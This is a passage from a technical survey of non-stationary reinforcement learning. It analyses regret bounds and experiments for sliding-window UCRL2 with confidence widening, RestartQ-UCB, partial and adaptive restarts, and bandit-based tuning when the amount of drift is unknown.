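Suppose the environments alternate every 250 steps, starting with the first, and the window is 1,000 steps long. The learner starts in state 1. For the first 500 steps, it presses red in state 1 and green in state 2. For the next 500, it presses green in state 1 and red in state 2. Its window then contains the following data.

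| State | Button | Steps | Presses | Moves to the other state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | 1–251 | 251 | 1 |
| 2 | green | 252–500 | 249 | 0 |
| 2 | red | 501–751 | 251 | 1 |
| 1 | green | 752–1,000 | 249 | 0 |

The estimated chance of leaving state 1 is 1/251 with the red button and zero with the green one. In the averaged model, a trip that really takes one step takes 251. The counts are correct, but the learner happened to press each button almost only while that button did nothing. If it could observe both buttons at every step, each would appear to work half the time, and the estimated trip would take two steps. The abstract of the journal version, *Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, describes the problem as old samples that "may falsely indicate that state transition rarely happens".

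A confidence set normally protects the learner from errors in its estimates, but here the set shrinks around the wrong value. Each button has about $W/4$ presses, so the interval narrows as $1/\sqrt W$ while the estimate stays close to zero. Cheung and colleagues prove that every model in the set has a diameter of at least order $\sqrt{W/\log W}$. This is a statement about long windows. With their intervals and a run of a million steps, a window of 1,000 still allows a model with a diameter of about 1.5, which is nearly right. With a window of 100,000, in which each environment lasts 25,000 steps at a time, no model in the set has a diameter below about 15. (The two diameters are calculated from their formula.)

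The large diameter can make the regret bound linear in $T$. In the analysis of UCRL2, each error in the transition probabilities can reduce the reward by up to $D$, where $D$ is the diameter of some model in the confidence set. Sampling noise then adds about $D\,S\sqrt A\,T/\sqrt W$ to the regret. If the smallest diameter in the set grows as $\sqrt W$, the square roots cancel and this term is proportional to $T$ for every choice of $W$.

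Ortner and colleagues prove a bound for restarts without enlarged intervals that depends on a mixed diameter, and the same two environments show how this diameter can become infinite. Combining the red buttons from the first environment with the green ones from the second gives an MDP in which no button works.

Neither example proves that a plain sliding window must perform badly. Cheung and colleagues fix the sequence of presses in advance, in step with the environment, and do not show that an optimistic learner would choose it. They believe the difficulty is fundamental, but they prove only that the usual argument for low regret fails.

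### Adding a fixed amount to the intervals

Their solution is to keep the window and make the confidence set for transitions larger than sampling noise requires. The algorithm is called Sliding Window UCRL2 with Confidence Widening, or SWUCRL2-CW. Its confidence set contains all transition probabilities $\tilde p$ that satisfy

$$\sum_{s'}\big|\tilde p(s'|s,a)-\hat p(s'|s,a)\big|\le 2\sqrt{\frac{2S\log(SAT/\delta)}{N(s,a)}}+\eta,$$

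where $N(s,a)$ counts visits in the $W$ steps before the episode and $\eta$ is the same for every state, action and episode. The reward intervals have no such addition, because errors in rewards cannot make a state look hard to reach.

In the button example, the widening lets the planner add $\eta/2$ to the estimated chance that a button works. The predicted trip then takes at most $2/\eta$ steps, however long the window is.

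Variation-aware UCRL also widens its intervals, but by the drift in the current phase, which it needs as input. The widening $\eta$, by contrast, is a constant chosen before the run, and it is usually larger than the recent drift but sometimes smaller.

An episode ends when the step number is a multiple of $W$, so the learner replans at least once every $W$ steps, or when the stopping rule from SW-UCRL triggers. The stopping rule causes most of the replanning. It can end up to about $SA(2+\log_2 W)\,T/W$ episodes in a run, while the first condition can end only $T/W$. For the machine with a window of 5,020 steps, the two together allow about 11,600 episodes in a million steps, compared with at most 83 for UCRL2.

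### Why a miss uses up the budget

If the true transition probabilities at the start of an episode lie in the widened set, the set contains a model with a diameter of at most $D$, and the usual argument for optimistic planning works. The regret at each step is then at most of the order of the sampling error and recent drift in the rewards, plus $D$ times the sum of the sampling error in the transitions, their recent drift and $\eta$. Changing policies adds a small loss.

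The harder case is an episode that starts with the true probabilities outside the widened set. With high probability, the sampling interval contains the average of the true probabilities over the visits in the window, so for some state and action the current probabilities must differ from this average by more than $\eta$. The probabilities at some step in the window must then also differ from the current ones by more than $\eta$, so the environment has used more than $\eta$ of its budget $B_p$ in the last $W$ steps.

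This limits how often such a miss can occur. But episodes can be short, so a single jump can cause misses in many consecutive episodes. To avoid counting the same drift twice, Cheung and colleagues count only misses that start more than $W$ steps apart. There are at most $B_p/\eta$ of these. Any other miss starts within $W$ steps after a counted one and ends at most $W$ steps later, so each counted miss accounts for at most $2W$ steps. Even if the learner loses a full unit of reward at each of these steps, the misses add at most $2B_pW/\eta$ to the regret.

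A small $\eta$ therefore allows many misses, and a large one makes the planner too optimistic for the whole run.

### The bound term by term

Apart from constants and logarithms, the regret of SWUCRL2-CW is at most

$$B_rW+D\,B_pW+\frac{\sqrt{SA}\,T}{\sqrt W}+\frac{D\,S\sqrt A\,T}{\sqrt W}+\frac{B_pW}{\eta}+D\,T\eta+\frac{D\,SAT}{W}+D\sqrt T.$$

The table gives the source of each term and its size in an example with two states, two actions, a diameter of 2, a million steps, and a drift of 0.5 in rewards and 0.5 in transitions. The window is 2,245 steps and $\eta$ is 0.034. The sizes are calculated from the formula, again without constants and logarithms.

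| Term | Source of the regret | Size |
|---|---|---|
| $B_pW/\eta$ | true environment outside the widened set | 33,500 |
| $B_rW$ | stale reward data | 1,100 |
| $\sqrt{SA}\,T/\sqrt W$ | sampling noise in rewards | 42,200 |
| $D\,B_pW$ | stale transition data | 2,200 |
| $D\,S\sqrt A\,T/\sqrt W$ | sampling noise in transitions | 119,400 |
| $D\,T\eta$ | widening | 67,000 |
| $D\,SAT/W$ | changes of policy | 3,600 |
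| $D\sqrt T$ | chance in the sequence of states, and planning error | 2,000 |

The sum is about 271,000, or 27% of the largest possible total reward. Stale data directly contribute little. Most of the regret comes from sampling noise, and most of the rest comes from the widening and the misses it does not prevent.

Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2019), in *Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, a longer version of the paper, recommend

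$$W=S^{2/3}A^{1/2}\sqrt{\frac{T}{B}},\qquad \eta=\sqrt{\frac{B_p\,W}{T}},$$

which are the values behind the table. The 2020 version makes the window three times longer and adds 1 to the budgets in both formulas. Either choice gives regret of order

$$D\,B^{1/4}\,S^{2/3}A^{1/2}\,T^{3/4},$$

with $B+1$ in place of $B$ for the 2020 version.

### Paying for a fixed allowance

Scheduled restarts with known drift achieve a regret bound of $B^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, so the new bound grows faster with $T$. The difference comes from the two terms that contain $\eta$.

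In a bandit, stale data add about $BW$ to the regret. Here the misses add about $BW/\eta$, and the widening adds about $T\eta$ if the factor $D$ is left aside. The best compromise makes the two equal at $\sqrt{BWT}$. This is larger than $BW$ whenever $BW$ is less than $T$. Setting it equal to the sampling noise, $T/\sqrt W$, gives

$$W=\sqrt{\frac{T}{B}},\qquad \text{Regret}\approx B^{1/4}\,T^{3/4}.$$

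For a million steps and a drift of 10, the window shrinks from 2,150 steps to 316, and the regret rises from about 21,500 to 56,200. The ratio between the two rates is $(T/B)^{1/12}$, which grows slowly. It is 2.6 in this example and would be 4.6 for a billion steps with the same drift. For a machine that wears at a steady rate, the loss per step settles at about $(B/T)^{1/4}$, or 5.6% at the rate of drift in the example, and halving it would require cutting the rate of wear to a sixteenth. (All these figures ignore constants, logarithms and the size of the environment.)

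In return, the learner needs much less prior information. It requires $T$ and the total budgets $B_r$ and $B_p$, but not the timing of the drift. Variation-aware UCRL is given the timing, so it can leave its confidence intervals unwidened in phases without drift. A learner given only the totals has to widen its intervals at every step, which adds the term $D\,T\eta$ to the regret bound.

SWUCRL2-CW helps when the cutting machine's risk of misalignment jumps from 5% to 15% at an unknown time, a case in which Variation-aware UCRL loses its sublinear guarantee. For a run of a million steps, the recommended window $W$ is about 5,020 steps and $\eta$ is about 0.032. The jump can put the true environment outside the widened set for at most $2W$ steps, about 1% of the run.

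The guarantee is still too weak to make the controller change its policy in a run of this length. The window holds about 3,100 fast runs after the jump, and with $\delta=1/T$ the sampling interval still includes a risk of zero. Even a controller that knew all the rewards exactly would therefore run fast from beginning to end, losing 0.11 units per step after the jump. In a run of a billion steps, the window would be about 159,000 steps long and would hold enough data to reject the fast setting. (These figures come from the algorithm's formulas and not from a simulation.)

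### Environments that need no widening

The button example depends on the action that leads from one state to the other changing repeatedly. Cheung and colleagues show that widening is unnecessary if, for every pair of states $s$ and $s'$, there is a single action that leads from $s$ to $s'$ with probability at least $\zeta$ throughout the run. The probabilities may still drift within this limit.

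If such an action succeeds with probability at least $\zeta$ at every step, its average probability of success over any selection of steps is also at least $\zeta$. In the averaged model, a learner that always chooses the action leading to its target therefore needs at most $1/\zeta$ steps in expectation to get there. With high probability, the ordinary confidence set then contains a model with a diameter of at most $1/\zeta$, so the learner can set $\eta$ to zero.

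Both terms with $\eta$ then disappear from the bound. With a window of $S^{2/3}A^{1/2}\big(T/(B+1)\big)^{2/3}\,$ steps, the regret is of order

$$\frac{1}{\zeta}\,(B+1)^{1/3}\,S^{2/3}A^{1/2}\,T^{2/3}.$$

The exponent on $T$ is again the same as for scheduled restarts. The learner still needs to know only the total budget, not $\zeta$.

The cutting machine meets the condition. The fast setting always has at least a 5% chance of causing misalignment, servicing always has a 25% chance of restoring alignment, and in each state the controller has an action that very probably keeps the machine there. So $\zeta$ is 0.05 and $1/\zeta$ is 20, the same as the machine's original diameter.

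Cheung and colleagues apply the result to a shop that sells one product. At the start of each period, the shop checks its stock and decides how many units to order. The order arrives immediately, customers buy as much as the stock allows, and unsold units carry over to the next period. The shop pays a fixed cost for each order, a price for each unit it buys, a holding cost for each unsold unit and a penalty for each lost sale. Demand is random, and its distribution drifts.

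Suppose every level of demand from zero up to the capacity of the shelf has probability at least $\zeta$ in every period. The shop can then reach any given stock level with probability at least $\zeta$ by filling the shelf, because customers buy exactly the difference with at least that probability. The same order works whatever the current demand distribution, so a sliding window is enough without widening. Cheung and colleagues obtain regret of order $(B+1)^{1/3}S\,T^{2/3}/\zeta$.

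The condition becomes stricter as the shelf grows. A shelf that holds 20 units has 21 demand levels, and their probabilities add up to at most 1, so $\zeta$ can't exceed 1/21 and the factor $1/\zeta$ is at least 21. Products that sell either a few units or a whole pallet would fail the condition, because some demand levels in between almost never occur.

The shop also cannot see how many sales it lost, a problem that the general theory does not cover. When the shelf is empty, demand may have matched the stock or far exceeded it, so the shop cannot calculate its reward. Cheung and colleagues use a technique from earlier work on inventory, which adds to each period's reward the penalty that the shop would pay if it lost every sale. The unknown lost sales cancel, leaving a reward that depends only on the order, the units sold and the units left over. The added amount depends on demand but not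 on the shop's decision, so it raises every policy's reward equally and leaves the regret unchanged.

### Simulations without an unwidened window

Cheung and colleagues tested SWUCRL2-CW on an MDP with two states and two actions over 5,000 steps, averaging results over 50 runs. The rewards follow cosine waves, so the better state keeps changing. One action always keeps the agent in its current state, while the other switches states with a probability that oscillates between 0.2 and 0.8. They ran all four combinations of slow and fast waves for rewards and transitions, with cycles of about 364 steps for slow waves and 28 for fast ones.

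SWUCRL2-CW collected at least 20% more reward than both UCRL2 and a version of UCRL2 that restarts every 292 steps, except when transitions drifted quickly and rewards drifted slowly, where the gain was 12%. A version of SWUCRL2-CW that tunes $W$ and $\eta$ during the run had similar gains. The algorithms performed better under drift in transitions than under drift in rewards, which Cheung and colleagues attribute to the widened confidence sets.

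The experiment's design does not support that explanation. None of the learners used a sliding window without widening, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of $\eta$ from the effect of forgetting old data. Also, the action that changes state always works with probability at least 0.2, so the test environment meets the condition under which widening is unnecessary, and averaging old data could not have produced the false barrier of the button example.

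The comparison with restarts is also uneven, because SWUCRL2-CW was given the variation budgets, while the restarting learner used the same restart interval in every setting, and that interval spanned about ten full cycles of the fast waves. The rewards range from −2.8 to 3.2, but the theorem assumes rewards between 0 and 1.

The simulations also provide little evidence about the recommended settings. With the budgets Cheung and colleagues state, the formula gives a window of about 13 steps when both waves are slow and 4 when both are fast. At those lengths, the confidence set excludes no transition probabilities, so a learner that followed the formula would plan as if any action could lead to any state.

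## The lower bound and an algorithm that nearly meets it

The guarantees so far for gradual drift allow regret of order $B^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ or more. The limit for bandits already rules out a better order, but it does not include the number of states or the time to travel between them. *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proves a lower bound that includes both. A lower bound is an amount of regret that every algorithm must incur in at least one environment.

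Their main setting is the episodic MDP, where the learner starts afresh from some initial state after every $H$ steps. A run of $T$ steps then has $T/H$ episodes. The budget $B$ adds up, for each of the $H$ steps, the largest change from one episode to the next, and the regret compares the learner in each episode with the best policy for that episode. For any algorithm, there is an episodic MDP in which the regret is at least of order

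$$S^{1/3}A^{1/3}B^{1/3}H^{2/3}T^{2/3}.$$

Mao and colleagues prove the same bound, with the diameter $D$ in place of $H$, for the setting in the previous sections, which has no resets.

### A fresh problem in every block

The shape of the bound follows from a short argument that leaves out $H$ and $D$. Suppose one of $SA$ options is better than the rest by $\varepsilon$, and the learner has a block of $W$ steps to find it. It can try each option about $W/(SA)$ times, so its estimates have a sampling error of about $\sqrt{SA/W}$. If $\varepsilon$ is about that size, the learner can't reliably tell which option is best, and it loses about $\varepsilon$ at most steps. Its total loss over the block is then about $\sqrt{SAW}$.

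Every $W$ steps, another option, drawn at random, becomes the best one. Nothing the learner has found out helps it guess which, so it faces the same problem again. Its total regret over the $T/W$ blocks is about $T\sqrt{SA/W}$.

Shorter blocks would increase this regret, but they would also use more of the budget. Each switch uses about $\varepsilon$, so all the switches use about $\varepsilon T/W=\sqrt{SA}\,T/W^{3/2}$. Setting this equal to $B$ gives

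$$W=(SA)^{1/3}\left(\frac{T}{B}\right)^{2/3},\qquad \text{Regret}\approx(SAB)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}.$$

Mao and colleagues make the argument precise with a two-state MDP from Jaksch, Ortner and Auer. One state pays 1 per step and the other pays nothing. Every action in the paying state leads back to the empty one with probability $1/D$. The empty state has $SA$ actions, each of which leads to the paying state with probability $1/D$, except for one good action that succeeds with probability $1/D+\varepsilon$. A learner that has not found the good action spends about half its time in each state. One that knows it earns roughly $D\varepsilon/4$ more per step, because each success brings about $D$ steps of pay. This is how the travel time enters the bound. (A standard extension spreads the $SA$ actions over $S$ states.)

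The rewards in this example are fixed and noiseless, so only the drift in transitions causes regret. The lower bound measures the regret from having to find the new good action after each switch. A perfect change detector would not reduce the bound, because knowing when a switch happens doesn't reveal which action is now good.

In the episodic setting, Mao and colleagues link $H$ copies of the two-state MDP in a chain, each with its own good action. The learner visits each copy only once per episode, and every switch changes all $H$ copies, so it uses $H$ times as much of the budget. Repeating the calculation with these changes gives the factor $H^{2/3}$.

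### The floor under steady drift

Suppose that the environment drifts at an average rate of $v=B/T$ per step for as long as the learner runs. Dividing the regret by $T$ gives a loss per step of order

$$(SAv)^{1/3}.$$

This lower bound does not depend on the run length, so more experience cannot bring the loss below it. With $SA=50$ and a drift of one millionth per step, the bound is about 0.04, ignoring constants. The blocks in the argument would be about 37,000 steps long. In each block, the learner could try each option about 740 times, and the best option's advantage would be no larger than the sampling error.

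As with the sliding-window bandit, halving the loss requires drift eight times slower. But here no method can improve on this cube-root scaling, even with unlimited computing power, because the learner can't observe enough before the environment changes again.

The size of the lower bound depends heavily on its constants. For the two-state MDP with 50 actions and a diameter of 20, the formula with the diameter gives a loss of 0.27 per step, but with the constants from the proof, the guaranteed loss is only about 0.0003. Both figures are calculated from the formulas. The constants in the upper bounds err in the opposite direction, so the theory leaves a range of several orders of magnitude for the loss on a particular machine.

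### Environments with a lower floor

The bound is also a worst case over environments. The hard example has frequent, small, unpredictable changes, and many real systems drift in ways that are easier for a learner to handle.

If the same average drift of one millionth per step comes as a jump of 0.2 every 200,000 steps, a learner that restarts at each jump loses about $\sqrt{SA/W}$ per step. With $W$ = 200,000, this is 0.016, less than half the lower bound of 0.037. The learner would have to detect the jumps, but this is easier when they are large.

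Less noise also reduces regret, at least in bandits. Zhang proves that for $B\ge1$ the best achievable regret is of order $(AQBT)^{1/3}+\sqrt{ABT}$, up to a logarithm and a cap at $T$, where $Q$ limits the sum over time of the largest reward variance at each step. With 50 arms and a drift of one millionth per step, the first term is 0.023 per step when the standard deviation is 0.5, the largest possible for rewards between 0 and 1. It falls to 0.005 when the standard deviation is 0.05. The second term, which comes from monitoring arms that may have improved, is then larger, at 0.007 per step. It shrinks with the square root of the drift, so drift only has to be four times slower to halve it. In the hard MDP, however, the rewards are already free of noise and all the randomness is in the transitions, so more precise reward measurements would not help.

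A cap on each arm's total drift can help even more. If no arm's reward can move by more than $B$ over the whole run, an arm that starts more than $2B$ below the best one can never overtake it, so the learner can drop it. Zhang uses this to reduce the regret with noiseless rewards from $\sqrt{ABT}$ to $B\sqrt{AT}$ when $B$ is below 1, apart from the regret from trying each arm once. With 50 arms, a million steps and $B=0.01$, the regret falls from about 700 to about 70. However, the learner has to know the cap, and steady drift eventually exceeds any cap.

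Regret may also be lower when the environment changes smoothly. *Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL* (Jali, Pathak and colleagues, 2025) cites Jia and colleagues (2023), who achieve lower regret in bandits whose rewards change smoothly.

The lower bound can be higher under a different objective. Ding, Jin and Lavaei (2022), in *Non-stationary Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, score the learner by the average of an exponential function of its total reward, which gives extra weight to either bad or good episodes. Their lower bound has the same powers of $S$, $A$ and $B$ but grows exponentially with the length of an episode. A cautious controller may therefore have a much higher minimum regret than one that maximizes its average reward.

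### Learning values without a transition model

Mao and colleagues also present an algorithm, RestartQ-UCB, whose regret comes close to their lower bound. It is model-free, meaning it does not estimate transition probabilities. For each step $h$ of an episode, state $s$ and action $a$, it keeps a Q-value $Q_h(s,a)$. This is an estimate of the total reward from step $h$ to the end of the episode if the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the best actions afterwards.

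The learner divides the run into epochs. At the start of each epoch, it deletes all its data and sets every $Q_h(s,a)$ to $H-h+1$, the maximum reward obtainable in the rest of the episode. It then always takes the action with the highest Q-value in its current state. Untried actions keep their high starting values, so the learner eventually tries them.

It updates a Q-value only after a batch of $n$ visits to that state and action at that step. The first batch has $H$ visits, and each batch is longer than the one before by a factor of about $1+1/H$. The update is

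$$Q_h(s,a)\leftarrow\min\left\{\bar r+\bar v+\sqrt{\frac{H^2\iota}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\iota}{n}},\;Q_h(s,a)\right\},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward in the latest batch, $\bar v$ is the average of the learner's estimates for the states that followed, and $\iota=\log(2/\delta)$. The square roots are a bonus for uncertainty, which plays the same role as the confidence set in UCRL2. Because of the minimum, Q-values can only fall during an epoch, so the learner needs a restart to notice that an action has improved.

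A first version of the algorithm adds an allowance for the drift within the epoch, which the learner would have to know in advance, as in Variation-aware UCRL. Mao and colleagues show that the algorithm does not need this allowance, because it raises all the estimates by the same amount and so has little effect on which action looks best. Leaving it out can make the estimates too low, by an error that accumulates over the remaining steps of the episode, but the order of the regret stays the same. When Ortner and colleagues left out their allowance, their bound included a diameter that could be infinite. This does not happen in the episodic setting, because the learner can lose at most the reward left in the episode from a wrong estimate.

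The sharpest version of RestartQ-UCB bases its bonus on the observed variance. It also learns a rough reference value for each state and then estimates only the remaining difference, which varies less. With $(SA)^{-1/3}B^{2/3}T^{1/3}$ epochs, and for long enough runs, its regret is at most of order

$$S^{1/3}A^{1/3}B^{1/3}\,H\,T^{2/3},$$

up to logarithms. Each epoch then lasts $(SA)^{1/3}(T/B)^{2/3}$ steps, exactly the block length in the lower-bound argument. The learner needs to know the total budget $B$ to set this length, though a variant called Double-Restart Q-UCB does not.

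The two bounds differ by a factor of $H^{1/3}$, which is 1.7 for episodes of 5 steps and 4.6 for episodes of 100. Mao and colleagues suspect that the lower bound is the loose one, because their hard example changes all $H$ steps of the episode at once, and an environment that changed them at different times might be harder.

"Long enough" is a demanding condition because the learner fixes its reference value for a state only after a number of visits proportional to $SAH^6$. For 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps, this is more than 300,000 visits to one state at one step of the episode, even before multiplying by a large constant. A simpler version of the algorithm does not use a reference value, but its bound has $H^{5/3}$ in place of $H$.

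### The combination lock experiment

Mao and colleagues tested the simpler version on a task where exploration is difficult. The learner's first action sends it down one of two paths, and in each state along the path only one action is correct. A wrong action leads to a dead end with a reward of $1/(8H)$ per step, and a correct action fails with probability 2%. The reward is 1 at the end of one path and 0.25 at the end of the other. The task has 10 states, 2 actions and 5,000 episodes of 5 steps, and the results are averages over 30 runs.

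In one setting, the two payoffs swap every 1,000 episodes. RestartQ-UCB collected 1.36 times as much reward as the same algorithm without restarts and 2.52 times as much as a restarting Q-learner that takes random actions 5% of the time to explore. In the other setting, the effect of the first action shifts gradually from one path to the other, and RestartQ-UCB again collected more than both. It restarted every 1,000 episodes, in step with the swaps, but other intervals gave very similar results.

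A fourth algorithm, LSVI-UCB-Restart, nearly matched its reward but needed more than 500 times as much computing time. It is also model-free and fits its value estimates by least squares. None of the competitors planned with an estimated transition model, so the experiment gives no evidence about whether such a model helps or hurts under drift.

### Whether a world model helps or hurts

The argument against world models therefore relies mostly on the bounds. Mao and colleagues also take Cheung and colleagues' button example as a sign that estimating a model may be a disadvantage under drift.

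The table compares the bounds, leaving out constants and logarithms. It includes NS-NAC, a model-free algorithm by Jali and colleagues that adjusts its policy directly in small steps. The last column is calculated from the powers of $B$ and $T$.

| Algorithm | Transition model | Resets | Order of regret | Cut in drift that halves the loss per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation-aware UCRL | yes | no | $D\,S A^{1/2}B^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | 8 times |
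| SWUCRL2-CW | yes | no | $D\,S^{2/3}A^{1/2}B^{1/4}T^{3/4}$ | 16 times |
| NS-NAC | no | no | $S^{1/2}A^{1/2}B^{1/6}T^{5/6}$ | 64 times |
| RestartQ-UCB | no | yes | $H\,S^{1/3}A^{1/3}B^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | 8 times |

RestartQ-UCB has the best bound, but it is the only algorithm in the table that gets resets. Among the other three, the model-free one has the weakest rate. Model-based algorithms can match the powers of $B$ and $T$ in RestartQ-UCB's bound when they get resets too. Ding and colleagues prove this for a model-based learner that restarts at fixed intervals, and Mao and colleagues derive it for a method by Domingues and colleagues (2021). Episodes limit the effect of a wrong transition estimate, so a model-based learner can do without the confidence widening that worsens SWUCRL2-CW's rate.

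The bounds for model-based and model-free learners differ more clearly in their dependence on the number of states. A model-based learner has to bound the error in $S$ transition probabilities, whereas a Q-learner only has to bound the error in the average value of the next state. Ding and colleagues analyse a learner of each kind, both with restarts, in the same setting. The model-based bound grows as $S^{2/3}H^2$ and the model-free one as $S^{1/3}H^{9/4}$, with all other factors equal. The model-free bound is therefore lower when $S$ exceeds $H^{3/4}$, as it does in most problems.

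However, a higher upper bound doesn't prove that a learner has higher regret. Bui, Parker and colleagues (2025) write in *Q-Learning with Shift-Aware Upper Confidence Bound in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* that model-based methods such as UCBVI have lower regret than optimistic Q-learning in environments that stay fixed between episodes. The extra factor of $S^{1/3}$ may come more from how the bounds are proved than from the use of a world model.

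A model for an episodic problem has $S^2AH$ transition probabilities, while a table of Q-values has $SAH$ entries, so with 1,000 states the model takes 1,000 times as much memory.

On the other hand, a model-based learner estimates rewards and transitions separately, so it can reuse one estimate when only the other has drifted. When the payoffs swap in the combination lock, the correct actions along both paths stay the same. A learner with a transition model could keep that model, measure the two payoffs again and replan. RestartQ-UCB discards what it has learned about the paths and has to find the correct actions again. The model-based advantage depends on knowing that only the rewards have changed, and a model-based learner that restarts completely loses it.

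Transition estimates can also be useful without planning. Bui and colleagues fit a density estimate to recent transitions and add it to a Q-learner. When a new transition looks unlikely under this estimate, the learner increases its exploration bonus. They report lower regret than ordinary optimistic Q-learning on several tasks, including one that allocates COVID-19 patients to hospitals.

These results show that, at least in episodic problems, a learner can come within a factor of $H^{1/3}$ of the lower bound without a world model, but they don't show that a world model hurts performance under drift.

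### Restarts that keep some of the data

On a fixed schedule, RestartQ-UCB still discards everything it has learned, although much of it stays true in most environments. In *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues (2025) propose three changes.

A partial restart raises each Q-value by the most that the true value can have changed, given the drift, instead of resetting it to its theoretical maximum as a full restart does. Suppose the learner has learned that a wrong action at the second step of the combination lock is worth 0.1. After a swap of payoffs, a full restart sets this value to 4, while a partial restart adds 0.75 and sets it to 0.85, so the learner needs far fewer visits to rule the action out again.

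This requires knowing the drift, which Nonaka and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. The total drift for the run is often too large to be useful. In their version of the lock, the payoffs swap 19 times, so the total drift in rewards is about 14, while no Q-value can exceed 5. The learner would instead need the drift since its last restart, which is similar to the phase-by-phase information that Variation-aware UCRL requires.

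Adaptive restarts replace the schedule. The learner records its total reward over three stretches of episodes, all the same length: the one in which it first learned the task, its best so far, and the latest. It restarts if getting the first reward for one more stretch, then the best reward for every stretch after that, would give a higher total than continuing to get the latest reward. For example, if these rewards are 40, 100 and 80, the learner restarts only when more than three stretches remain.

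Selective restarts change only some of the Q-values. When the estimated return from a state and action shifts by more than a set threshold, the learner adjusts the Q-values along the paths that led there. The size of the adjustment is determined by a heuristic that has no proof.

Nonaka and colleagues tested these ideas on the combination lock and on RandomMDP, a generated environment with five states, five actions and five-step episodes that keeps changing toward new random targets. They ran five repetitions on each, lasting 100,000 steps on the lock and 50,000 on RandomMDP.

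| Method | Environment | Reduction in regret relative to RestartQ-UCB |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive and partial restarts | RandomMDP | 74% |
| Adaptive and partial restarts | lock with abrupt swaps | 45% |
| Selective restarts with RandomizedQ | lock with abrupt swaps | 91% |

The first two rows support the idea that full, scheduled forgetting is wasteful. On RandomMDP, the schedule's formula gives about 26 epochs in 10,000 episodes, and Nonaka and colleagues observed that most of the restarts came when the learner's policy was still good. The 91% is harder to interpret, because RandomizedQ is a different Q-learning algorithm that updates its estimates more often and explores by random sampling. Without a run of RandomizedQ under scheduled restarts, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the selective restarts. RandomizedQ with selective restarts also began to accumulate regret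 after several thousand episodes.

In tuning, RestartQ-UCB performed best with $\delta=2$, which makes $\iota$ zero and removes the uncertainty bonus. The regret bound does not apply at this setting because $\delta$ is supposed to be a probability. On these tasks, the high starting values after each restart produced enough exploration, and the bonus that the proof requires only slowed learning.

None of the three methods has a regret bound, and Nonaka and colleagues note that adaptive restarts can do worse than scheduled ones in some environments. The adaptive rule triggers a restart only when the learner's own reward falls. If an action the learner has stopped using becomes the best one, the learner's reward stays the same and it never restarts, whereas a scheduled restart would eventually make it try that action again.

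## When the amount of drift is unknown

Most of the algorithms above need to know, before the run begins, how much the environment will change. SWUCRL2-CW, the sliding-window learner with widened confidence sets, uses the drift budget $B$ to set both its window $W$ and its widening $\eta$. Cheung and colleagues also work out what happens if the learner ignores $B$ and uses

$$W=S^{2/3}A^{1/2}\sqrt{T},\qquad \eta=\sqrt{W/T}.$$

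Leaving aside the size of the environment, sampling noise and widening then add about $T^{3/4}$ to the regret. Each unit of drift adds about as much again, through episodes in which the true environment lies outside the widened set. The regret is of order

$$D\,(B+1)\,S^{2/3}A^{1/2}\,T^{3/4},$$

so it grows in proportion to $B$, whereas the tuned version grows only as $B^{1/4}$. For a million steps and a drift of 10, the factors in $B$ and $T$ come to about 348,000 without tuning and 56,200 with it. Once $B$ reaches $T^{1/4}$, which is about 32 here, the untuned bound exceeds the largest possible reward. A machine that wears by one millionth per step reaches that point after 10⁸ steps, and its controller has no guarantee for any longer run.

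These settings amount to a guess that $B$ is 1. Other guesses are possible, and it is safer to guess high. If the learner overestimates $B$ by a factor of 16, the terms for noise and widening double. If it underestimates $B$ by the same factor, the term for misses becomes eight times as large. (This is arithmetic on the regret bound, as are the figures above.)

### A bandit algorithm that picks the window

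Cheung and colleagues choose the settings $(W,\eta)$ by trial and error instead of relying on a guess. Their Bandit-over-Reinforcement Learning algorithm (BORL) treats each pair of settings as an arm in a bandit problem. It divides the run into blocks of equal length. At the start of each block, a master algorithm picks a pair from a fixed list, and SWUCRL2-CW restarts with those settings. When the block ends, the master algorithm uses the block's total reward to update how it chooses pairs.

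The payoff of a pair changes as the environment drifts, so the master can't be an ordinary optimistic bandit algorithm. Cheung and colleagues instead use a method from the EXP3 family, which makes no assumption about how payoffs arise. It keeps a weight for each pair, picks pairs at random in a way that favors heavier ones, and raises a pair's weight when it yields a high reward. Plain EXP3 would be enough for a bandit, but in an MDP each block begins in the state where the previous block ended, so the master's earlier choices affect later payoffs. BORL therefore uses EXP3.P, a variant whose guarantee holds even if payoffs depend on past choices.

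With high probability, BORL's regret is of the same order as that of SWUCRL2-CW with the right settings. The search for those settings leaves the order unchanged only because SWUCRL2-CW's own rate of $T^{3/4}$ is already slow. A master of this kind, with $K$ pairs of settings and blocks of $M$ steps, has regret of about $\sqrt{KMT}$. The blocks must be long enough to hold any window the learner might need, which for $B=1$ means about $\sqrt T$ steps. The search therefore adds about $\sqrt K\,T^{3/4}$ to the regret, even in an environment that never changes.

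The bound omits logarithmic factors, including $\sqrt K$, but $\sqrt K$ matters in a short run. Suppose the list has ten windows and ten widenings. A million steps make 1,000 blocks of 1,000 steps, so the master can try each of the 100 pairs about ten times, and $\sqrt K\,T^{3/4}$ is 316,000, almost a third of the largest possible reward. The bound also compares the master only with the best single pair for the whole run. If a machine wears slowly for years and then quickly, that pair is a compromise between the two periods.

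Mao and colleagues apply a similar idea to RestartQ-UCB, their Q-learner with scheduled restarts, which uses $B$ only to set the time between restarts. Their Double-Restart Q-UCB adapts to the drift during the run, and its regret is of order

$$S^{1/3}A^{1/3}B^{1/3}H\,T^{2/3}+H^{3/4}T^{3/4},$$

where $H$ is the length of an episode. The first term is the regret of RestartQ-UCB with a known budget, and the second is the price of not knowing it. The second has the larger power of $T$, but it overtakes the first only when $T$ exceeds $(SAB)^4H^3$. For an environment the size of the combination lock, with 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps, that takes 20 million steps if $B$ is 1 and 2 × 10¹¹ if $B$ is 10. Under steady drift, where $B$ grows with $T$, the first term is proportional to $T$ and the second soon becomes negligible by comparison.

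### Copies on many time scales

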